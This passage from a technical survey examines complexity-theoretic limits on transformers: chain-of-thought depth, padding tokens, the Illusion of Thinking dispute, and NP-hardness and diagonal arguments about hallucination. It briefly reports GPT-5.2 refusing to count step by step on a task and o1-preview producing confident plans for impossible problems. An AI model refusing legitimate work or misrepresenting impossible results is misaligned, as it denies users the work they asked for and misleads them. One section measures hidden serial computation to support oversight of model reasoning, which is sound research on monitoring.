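- *A weaker version of ETH.* Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many bounds based on ETH survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a 1990 hypothesis that rules out only running times like 2^(n^0.99). This doesn't help with attention. A truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors would only imply an algorithm for satisfiability that takes something like 2^(0.995n) steps, which the 1990 hypothesis allows.

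Chukhin also proved, without assuming any conjecture, that AC0 circuits need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve orthogonal vectors, for every fixed ε > 0, if the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. This is weak evidence about algorithms in general, because AC0 circuits cannot add up a long list of bits, and Fischer notes that the recent refutations all came from algebraic algorithms.

Much of the remaining evidence for the conjecture is that many people have tried and failed to refute it. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier, which gave little more than such failures and his own opinion as grounds for believing two similar conjectures. The first is that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes quadratic time, and the second is that finding the shortest routes between all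 pairs of points in a network takes cubic time. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams disproved both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

Such small improvements refute a bound only if it has no slack. In the orthogonal vectors problem with three lists, you look for one vector from each list such that no position has a 1 in all three. Under the corresponding conjecture, this takes about n³ steps. A single pass of a fixed transformer takes only about n², so if the conjecture holds, the transformer cannot solve the problem at every size. This would remain true if someone found an algorithm that took n^2.99 steps. The circuit bound doesn't cover this task, because a constant-depth circuit can check all n³ combinations in parallel. The bounds on attention, by contrast, have no slack, because any fixed reduction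 in the exponent 2 refutes them.

For state-space models, part of Alman and Yu's conclusion needs no conjecture. To find the most similar pair of documents, a model has to detect when two are identical, so a model that reads its input once must store which documents have already appeared. For n documents drawn from n² possible ones, this takes at least n·log₂ n bits, or about 20 million bits for a million documents. A model whose total state across all layers is smaller than this must fail on some input, however long it spends on each document.

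Even a refutation of the orthogonal vectors conjecture might not make long prompts any faster to process. For a million tokens, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², and a slightly larger constant factor would cancel the gain. Attention could also become faster in practice even if the quadratic bound holds, because the bound allows any constant-factor speed-up, and Alman and Song's nearly linear algorithm works when the entries of the queries and keys are small enough. To find out whether a trained model could use such an algorithm, you would have to measure those entries and how much approximation error the model can tolerate.

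## What changes when the model writes out intermediate steps?

The circuit bounds limit how much computation a network can do in sequence before it produces a token, but not how many tokens it produces. When a model writes a token and reads it back, the result of one pass becomes an input to the first layer of the next. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A network with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can run up to L·(T + 1) layers in sequence, and T can grow with the input while L stays fixed.

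### One token per move

Take the five cups and the same three swaps again. A model that writes down the contents of the cups after each swap produces this:

| Swap | Contents of cups 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None yet | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Cups 1 and 3 | 3 2 1 4 5 |
| Cups 3 and 5 | 3 2 5 4 1 |
| Cups 4 and 2 | 3 4 5 2 1 |

The model needs only the previous row and the next swap to write each row. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, and a small feed-forward network can hold it. The same network works for any number of swaps, as long as the model can find the next swap in the prompt.

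Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how an attention head can find the swap whose number matches the number of rows written so far. Attention computes averages, so a count x at position i comes out as x/i, and the same count gives different numbers at different positions. Their construction forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and applies layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales a vector to a fixed length. This cancels the i, so two such vectors have a dot product of 1 exactly when their counts are equal, which lets the head pick out the matching swap.

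This proves that suitable weights exist, but trained models probably work differently. In 32-bit arithmetic, the dot product for counts of 64 and 65 already rounds to 1, so the head could not distinguish the two counts.

Li and colleagues tested whether small transformers can learn to track five objects by writing out each intermediate arrangement. Written steps give a network more sequential depth, but they also give it extra training targets, one for each intermediate arrangement. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained some networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without reading them back. Accuracy without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one object out of five. Only the networks that read the earlier steps did well. With the extra targets alone, shallow networks could add numbers modulo 7, a task inside TC0, for sequences of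 reasonable length. This is good evidence that a lack of depth caused the failures on permutations, since adding depth removed them and adding training targets alone didn't.

### How many steps are enough?

How much written steps help depends on how their number grows with the input length n.

| Written tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only AC0 with fixed precision, or TC0 with logarithmic precision and fixed-point numbers |
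| About n | Every regular language, including permutation tracking |
| About n² | Among other things, reachability along one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The first row comes from Li and colleagues. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens, each 0 or 1. There are about a million possible chains, and a circuit can check them all at once by testing whether every token in a chain is the one the network would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. When the chains' length is proportional to log n, the number of chains is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays shallow and of polynomial size.

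With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the argument still holds, but there are about 10^94 possible chains of 20 tokens. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about what writing 20 tokens can do for a real prompt. In a 96-layer model, writing 20 tokens raises the number of layers applied in sequence from 96 to 2,016.

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can check. Five-object tracking needs a machine with 120 states, and the model can write down one state per token. If precision is fixed and the network rounds after every addition, linearly many steps let it recognize more languages. This result needs no unproven assumption, because PARITY is a regular language outside AC0. With logarithmic precision, the same result depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that linearly many steps are not enough to recognize all context-free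 languages unless some algorithm can parse them in about n² time, which is faster than any known method.

For the last row, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, including the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To read the tape, the network adds up the moves so far to find the machine's position, then retrieves the last symbol written there. Conversely, the model can't compute anything outside P, because polynomially many passes take polynomial time in total.

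Li and colleagues prove a similar theorem in which each token gives the output of one gate in a circuit. The position encodings store the circuit's description, so the networks are non-uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights at every length, but they assume idealised averaging attention, positions that cannot attend to themselves, and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation.

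### Dots instead of steps

A model gains no sequential depth by writing a row of dots. Since the dots are the same for every problem, you could put them in the prompt and process them all in one pass. They give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but every path through it still has only L layers.

Filler tokens can still help by adding parallel work. London and Kanade's fixed-precision networks needed them to compute everything in AC0. In the 2025 paper *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that transformers with averaging attention and polynomially many filler tokens compute exactly TC0. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough for these transformers to track five objects at every input length.

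Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a small transformer can learn to use filler. Their main task was to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero, which a network can do by checking many combinations in parallel. On the longest lists, accuracy was about two thirds without filler and 100% with it. The networks learned to use filler only when their training data also included worked solutions whose parts could be computed in parallel.

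Li and colleagues say their theory explains an earlier experiment in which a language model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered immediately. The result fits the theory, but nobody had trained that model to use dots, so it might have failed even on tasks where such filler can help.

### How many steps does a task need?

Lower bounds on the number of written steps are rarer than upper bounds, and each depends on a simplified model of a transformer.

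Peng and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of tokens a single attention layer must write to follow a chain of K links, such as the boss of the boss of the boss of Ann. The proof divides the list of links between Alice and Bob, so that every link on Alice's half leads to an item on Bob's half and vice versa. Alice and Bob can work out each token the layer writes by exchanging 2H(d+1)p bits, with H, d and p as before. By an older theorem, if they take too few turns to follow the chain one link at a time, they must exchange roughly n/(2000K) bits, where n is the number of items in each half. If the layer writes far fewer than K tokens and n is large enough, they exchange fewer bits than this, so the layer can't follow the chain.

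With the constants in the proof, the bound covers chains of up to √(n/(H·d·p))/100 links. For a layer of GPT-3's size, n must be about 20 trillion for the bound to cover 100 links. The obvious method writes one token per link, so the theorem mostly confirms that a single layer cannot use far fewer.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 proof by Alireza Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues that models with hard attention need a number of written steps at least proportional to n to compute parity, multiply or find the median. The assumption of hard attention is essential, because all three tasks are in TC0 and the circuit bound therefore does not rule out ordinary attention computing them with no written steps.

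Tomlinson and colleagues derive their bounds from a communication model called BAPO. Wherever the input is cut, only *a* bits summarizing the first part and the contents of *b* tokens that the model selects from it can pass to the second part. They prove that if *a* and *b* stay constant as the input grows, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input length for MAJORITY and a version of the three-number problem, and at least in proportion to the number of links for reachability.

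For MAJORITY, the proof goes like this:

1. Build more than 2^a possible first parts with different numbers of ones. At least two of them must have the same summary.
2. Arrange them so that the tokens the model looks up are identical in both.
3. Add a second part that tips the majority one way for one input and the other way for the other.
4. The model now has the same information in both cases, so it writes the same token. Repeat the argument for each further token. The construction needs more shared tokens every time, and runs out of room only when the number of steps is proportional to n.

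The result depends heavily on the summary having constant size. A summary of log₂(n + 1) bits could hold the number of ones among n input bits, and the model would then need no written steps. For 101 input bits, that is 7 bits, while an attention layer of GPT-3's size can deliver almost 200,000 bits. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, small transformers with ordinary attention also learned MAJORITY in a single pass. BAPO assumes that large models have a narrow channel for information, which the architecture alone doesn't imply.

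Large models do behave somewhat as if they had one. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instances of the three problems with sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the size increased. With reasoning on, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size. On tasks that BAPO classes as easy, such as finding the largest number, token use was much lower and often levelled off.

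Linear token use shows only that the model used a linear method, not that it needed one. A better test limited the number of words GPT-5.2 could write. With a limit of 50 or 100 words, accuracy on the three-number problem and on reachability fell as the instances grew, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at size 101. Raising the limit removed the failures, so the limit caused them. The theorem gives no constants, so no one could have predicted from it that 100 words would be too few. On MAJORITY, the written steps failed for a different reason. GPT-5.2 often refused to count one bit at a time or jumped straight to a wrong total.

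### Serial depth in actual numbers

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how much sequential work Google's Gemma 3 models can do between written tokens. They are interested in oversight, because people can read long reasoning if it has to pass through written text. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations between two human-interpretable points, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

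Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and so does applying a function to a single number. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n, because the circuit can add them in pairs. The shallowest circuit is too hard to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues set an upper limit on its depth by adding up these counts along the longest path in the models' actual design.

| Model | Depth for a text of T tokens | At the maximum length |
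|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 operations, but writing 1,000 tokens could raise the 27B model's total to nearly 12 million.

To prove from these figures that a Gemma model must fail at a task, someone would have to show that the task needs more depth than the model has. The familiar examples need far less. A circuit that combines moves in pairs can track five objects through a million moves in 20 rounds, which fits easily within Gemma 3 1B's limit of 4,490 operations. The limit doesn't establish whether the model's trained weights use that depth well.

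The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces a block of text by revising it repeatedly. The model's depth is at most 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between revisions, and at most 608,016 if they can't. The corresponding limit for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time, is 21,235. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed standard for what counts as interpretable, which developers could apply before training. By their measure, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers.

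### Is there a "Deterministic Horizon"?

Two works from 2026 claim a much lower limit that applies even with written steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve language models puzzles that required rearranging 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. On the harder puzzles, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning in text and 76% to 94% with access to an exact solver. The "horizon" is the number of swaps at which accuracy without tools falls to 50%, and it lay between 19 and 31.

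Guo and colleagues model the chance of an error at step d as ε₀ + γ·d/150. They chose ε₀ = 0.02 and γ = 0.15 to match GPT-4o's measured accuracy, so the resulting horizon of 22.3 swaps is not an independent prediction. Their theoretical bound on attention allows about 2^18,425 distinguishable states, far more than the roughly 2^44 orderings of 16 items, and they acknowledge that this bound is not what limits the models. They also report that the horizon grows with the square root of the model's width, but this is a fit to four models, and a formula based on parameter count fits at least as well.

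A model could solve these puzzles by repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order and writing out the new arrangement each time. Each step is simple, and the method always reaches the target in the fewest possible swaps. Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 optimal solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Guo and colleagues take this as support for a limit set by the architecture, but they concede that larger models and datasets would be needed to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of data.

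*The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's doctoral thesis (2026), goes further and claims to prove that training cannot move the ceiling, which can be computed from the number of layers L and the width d. The theorem has no numerical constant, so the 2.74 in the thesis's formula, 2.74·ln L·√(ln d), comes from a fit to twelve models. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this formula predicts a horizon of 27, while the one in the conference paper gives 20. The two works used different tasks, but that should not matter if the architecture alone sets the limit.

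The proof also drops a factor of d, which is 4,096 for this model. It takes the network's capacity to be d·O(log n) bits, divides this by O(log d) bits per step, and concludes that there are O(log n) steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also counts against the claim, since it tracks a state without error for any number of steps with a fixed number of layers, although it uses idealised attention. Both works measure a real decline in accuracy on long tasks, but they fit the limit to the data rather than deriving it from the architecture.

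### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about long written reasoning began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.

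On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Many readers took the paper as proof that such models do not really reason.

Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the model Claude Opus listed as an author. Lawsen later described it as a joke that contained mistakes, but it made three points that people took seriously:

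- *Output length.* A full list of moves for a large tower doesn't fit in the number of tokens the models may write.
- *Unsolvable puzzles.* River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures.
- *Answer format.* When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

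Some of the River Crossing puzzles were indeed unsolvable, which undermines the results for larger groups. Output length explains less of the Tower of Hanoi results. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 10 disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000. A full list of moves for 13 disks would exceed that limit, but accuracy had already collapsed with fewer disks. Writing a correct program shows that a model can produce the algorithm, which is easier than carrying out a thousand moves without a mistake.

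No bound in complexity theory predicts this collapse. If a model writes down the position after each move, the next move is a simple calculation. Even without the written positions, which disk moves at step i depends only on how many zeros i ends with in binary. One wrong move spoils the whole answer, so a small, constant error rate would be enough to produce the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves 8 disks in 77% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 12 disks in under 2%.

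Later experiments partly support both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) found that models could solve River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable puzzles. But the models still failed Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they only had to produce a few moves at a time.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and told it the strategy. Each call to the model saw only the current position and chose one move, and the system took a vote among several calls before moving on. The model was still a transformer, so earlier attempts had failed because errors built up over a long text, not because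 of the architecture.

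## Do NP-hardness and undecidability show that language models must fail?

Several well-known arguments that language models must fail rely on general facts about computation rather than on how a transformer works. Some tasks take more time than a model spends on them, and no algorithm can solve certain others. Many of these arguments involve NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including satisfiability. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem gets some instances wrong, but NP-hardness alone doesn't determine which instances those are or how common they are.

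### Tasks that need more computation than the model does

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models perform too few operations to do some tasks. They estimate that, because of attention, each pass over N tokens takes about N²·d operations, where d is the length of each token's vector, whatever the text is about. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for any prompt of 17 tokens. Their theorem is that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. For the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. They conclude that AI agents cannot do such tasks or check each other's work on them.

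The core of this is true, because nothing can finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires. The hard part is showing that a task does require that many steps. The time hierarchy theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that any particular everyday task is one of them. Most of Sikka and Sikka's own examples need less than they assume:

- *Counting strings.* They include the question of how many strings of length k a set of n tokens allows, because there are exponentially many. The answer is n^k, which takes a few multiplications.
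- *Listing the strings.* This does take exponentially long, but the model runs another pass for every token it writes, so its computation grows with the list. It runs out of room for output, as a person with a notebook would.
- *Multiplying matrices.* The textbook method takes n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by their own formula a single pass takes at least 4n⁴·d operations. The task doesn't need n³ steps either. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.
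- *Checking a shortest route.* To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they would compare it with about 10^17 others. They get this figure by ruling out all shortcuts. An algorithm from 1962 finds the shortest route in about n²·2^n steps, or 420 million for 20 cities. That is less than 1% of what the small Llama model does with 17 tokens. The model may still be unable to run this algorithm in one pass, but a shortage of operations isn't the reason.

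Checking an answer can also take much less computation than producing it. To test whether A·B = C for three n×n matrices, you can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones, which takes only about n² steps. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million.

For some models and tasks, reaching the threshold would also take a longer prompt than the model accepts. If a task takes n³ steps and the prompt has about n tokens, the task exceeds N²·d only when n is larger than d. For GPT-3, d is 12,288, while the longest prompt has 2,048 tokens.

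Sikka and Sikka don't expect reasoning models to escape the limit, because each token still takes the same amount of computation and the models can't write nearly enough tokens for many tasks. In the first reason, they overlook that more tokens mean more passes through the model, and so more computation in total. The second is correct for tasks that do need that many tokens. They also concede that several models working together can do more than a single model, but a model that reads back its own output is already a series of repeated calls. And they count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly, so high accuracy could never count against their claim.

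A narrower version of the argument is correct. You can't rely on an answer that took less computation than the task requires. For example, a user can ask in 30 tokens for the first digit of the result of applying SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, to some word a billion times in a row. This takes more than a trillion elementary operations, and nobody knows a shortcut. The small Llama model performs about 200 billion operations on such a prompt, so if it answers immediately, it has to guess. But an ordinary computer can do this calculation in minutes, so a model that writes and runs a short program can get it right.

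### Planning with five blocks

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) makes a similar argument about planning, which often requires a hard search through possible actions. It argues that language models do "approximate retrieval", reconstructing likely text from patterns in their training data, and that people mistake the result for reasoning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) adds that an ordinary language model's running time depends only on the length of its output, however hard the problem is.

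Their evidence comes from PlanBench, a set of planning problems that the group has used since 2022. In the main test, a model has to rearrange stacks of three to five blocks, moving one block at a time. Other versions of the same problems disguise the names of the actions and objects. The table gives the share of 600 problems that each system solved without seeing an example.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names | Random strings as names |
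|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planning program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Complexity theory cannot explain the failures of the older models. Changing the names leaves the computational problem the same, yet it cut Llama's accuracy from 62.6% to 0.8%. This supports Kambhampati's claim that the models were recalling familiar plans. The problems are also tiny. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, and you can reach any of them by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks.

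The reasoning model o1 reasons in text before it answers, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that it contains an ordinary language model. If they are right, its scores show that the earlier failures were not a limit on language models in general. But o1 was still far from reliable, solving only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

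Later models did better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks based on a recent planning competition and checked every solution with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Disguising the names in the tasks lowered Gemini's score, but it remained competitive with the best planners.

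Kambhampati's point about guarantees still holds. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem and guaranteed that its plans were correct, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the ordinary version and offered no such guarantee. He recommends that a language model propose plans and a separate program check them. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, uses o1 this way, as a better but still fallible source of plans.

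Kambhampati also doubts that models can check their own plans. For problems in NP, checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but he thinks this doesn't matter for a system that retrieves likely verdicts. Two studies by his group in 2023 found that self-checking made the results worse. Sikka and Sikka, by contrast, distrust such checks because they think checking is often harder than the task itself.

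### A truth chosen to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the most general of the four arguments. It defines a "ground truth" as a function f that gives one correct answer to every possible question. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however much training it has had, it gets at least one question wrong. The paper proves that for every language model there is a computable f with respect to which the model hallucinates.

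The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. First, list all the models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and list all possible questions. With yes-or-no answers, the start of the table might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
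| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth, f | no | yes | no |

We now define the true answer to each question as the opposite of the bold answer on the diagonal. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. When the answers can be any text, Xu and colleagues choose an f whose answer to question i differs from those of models 0 through i. Model k is then wrong about question k and every question after it.

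The theorem is true and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Like Turing's halting theorem, it applies to every computable system, including a pocket calculator. But the function f has nothing to do with the questions people ask. To compute f on question i, you run model i on the question and return a different answer. If the list of models includes every polynomial-time program, no polynomial-time program can compute f.

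A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and urge caution about what diagonal arguments mean in practice. The probabilities of all possible questions add up to one, so some finite set of questions accounts for at least 99.9% of what users ask. A table of correct answers to that set would fail at most once in a thousand questions on average. Diagonalisation doesn't rule out such a table, though it might be impossibly large and training might not find anything equivalent.

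Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover errors on problems within a model's abilities, which can come from causes such as poor training data. An invented court case or a wrong birthday is an error of this kind, because a short table could hold the right answer. Xu and colleagues also note that a model that always declines to answer never hallucinates.

They write that their third theorem doesn't cover models with search engines or code interpreters, because tools supply information about f that the training examples don't contain. But a model and its tools together still form a computable system, so the diagonal method can produce another function that this system fails to compute. The exemption makes sense only if f is fixed in advance, and in that case either a suitable tool or a suitable model can supply the right answers.

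### Hard problems with easy instances

Xu and colleagues also list ordinary problems on which they say hallucination is guaranteed. One is satisfiability, on which they say all existing models must hallucinate if P ≠ NP. This follows only if a model has to solve every formula, since many formulas are easy.

Suppose every clause in a formula has two conditions, as in "x is true or y is true". If x is false, y must be true, which may settle a third variable, and so on. A program can solve any formula of this kind quickly by following these chains. With three conditions per clause, the problem is NP-complete, but programs called satisfiability solvers use similar chains to handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Random formulas with few clauses per variable are usually easy to satisfy, and the hardest tend to have about 4.3.

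The travelling salesman problem is also NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points in a chip-design problem and proved that no shorter one exists. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up on a problem and is now a starting point for trying other approaches.

An approximate answer is often enough. If every clause of a formula has three different variables, setting each variable by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. But guaranteeing even slightly more than seven eighths whenever the whole formula is satisfiable is itself NP-hard.

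Defenders of the complexity arguments can reply that some people look for the worst case. Cryptographers generate hard instances on purpose, and an attacker can do the same against a deployed system. Whether an instance is hard is also often difficult to tell in advance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Complexity no bar to AI* takes a middle position, writing that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially if you consider approximate answers to average instances.

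### Learning to behave like a person

The objection about approximate answers does not work against van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, because they ask for very little accuracy. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. She only needs to find, with some reasonable probability, a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that even this is intractable:

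1. Take a set of data in which each example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Someone promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. By a 2022 theorem of Shuichi Hirahara, finding out which is the case is intractable.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it these examples, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
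3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If a perfect program exists, the method will produce something better than chance. If no good program exists, it can't.
4. The test would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly. Since that is impossible, no such learning method exists.

The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, which is still an open question. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis didn't affect this assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", with no real resemblance to a human mind.

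Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the error in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof gives it arbitrary data, on which it could fail even if it succeeds on human data. The appendix to the original paper requires a method that works whatever the distribution of the data, and under that requirement the proof holds. But the theorem is then about learning in general, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are unlearnable.

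Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to classify this standard collection well. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether all its clauses have two conditions, which would make it easy to solve.

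A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, because that bias might happen to suit human data. One could try to find human behaviour that is provably unlearnable, such as encrypting messages with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such tasks. Including what they write down in the data may make the learning problem easier, and leaving it out may make the problem unnatural. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, not that it is feasible.

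Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI systems already seem human-like. They respond that the likeness disappears under rigorous tests, and that the systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations. This response is hard to reconcile with the low accuracy their theorem requires. A model that correctly predicts the next token of human text one time in ten, from 50,000 possible tokens, is 5,000 times better than chance. They could reply that the theorem is about how the computation needed for learning grows as situations become more complex, but it doesn't specify a level of complexity at which learning becomes infeasible.

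### Limits that people share

Another common objection is that these arguments would also rule out human intelligence. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, develops a version based on evolution, a physical process that produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

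This argument counts against the claim that creating human-level language is intractable for every physical process. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, who discuss learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples. Evolution also produced human-level language in one species, whereas an intractability theorem concerns a method that must work for every possible instance.

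Defenders can accept that people have the same limits and still argue that the limits matter. In the LessWrong discussion of *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI*, one commenter writes that complexity sets a "soft limit" in some circumstances, and that it is useful to know which ones. No person or machine can solve every instance of an undecidable problem, but systems differ in what they do when they can't find the answer. A satisfiability solver that runs out of time reports that it has no result, while o1-preview wrote complete plans for most of the impossible block problems. Whether a model gives a confident wrong answer depends on how developers train and use it.

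Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete have the same weakness as these impossibility arguments. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes evidence that even models with random weights can have similar computational power, although nobody would expect such models to be useful for planning a journey.

### Theorem proving

Mathematics is a good test of the arguments from undecidability. The standard language for mathematical proofs is first-order logic, which includes phrases like "for every" and "there exists". In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. Xu and colleagues list this problem among those on which every computable model must hallucinate.

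A simple program can nevertheless find a proof of any provable statement. It goes through all possible texts in order of length and checks whether each one is a valid proof. If the statement has a proof, the program eventually reaches it. If not, the program may run forever, and no algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. In practice the search is too slow to be useful, and if P ≠ NP, no method finds every short proof quickly. But these limits don't show that a proof of any particular conjecture can't be found.

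In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI proofs of several major conjectures. Aaronson's post mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, along with VP ≠ VNP, the exponent of matrix multiplication, and the number of linear gates needed to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. For inputs of size N, that number is about N·√(log N). From the 1960s until earlier that autumn, the best known was N·log N. The companies have repeatedly backed up their results with Lean certificates, and Aaronson assumes that a proof they release is correct unless there is evidence against it.

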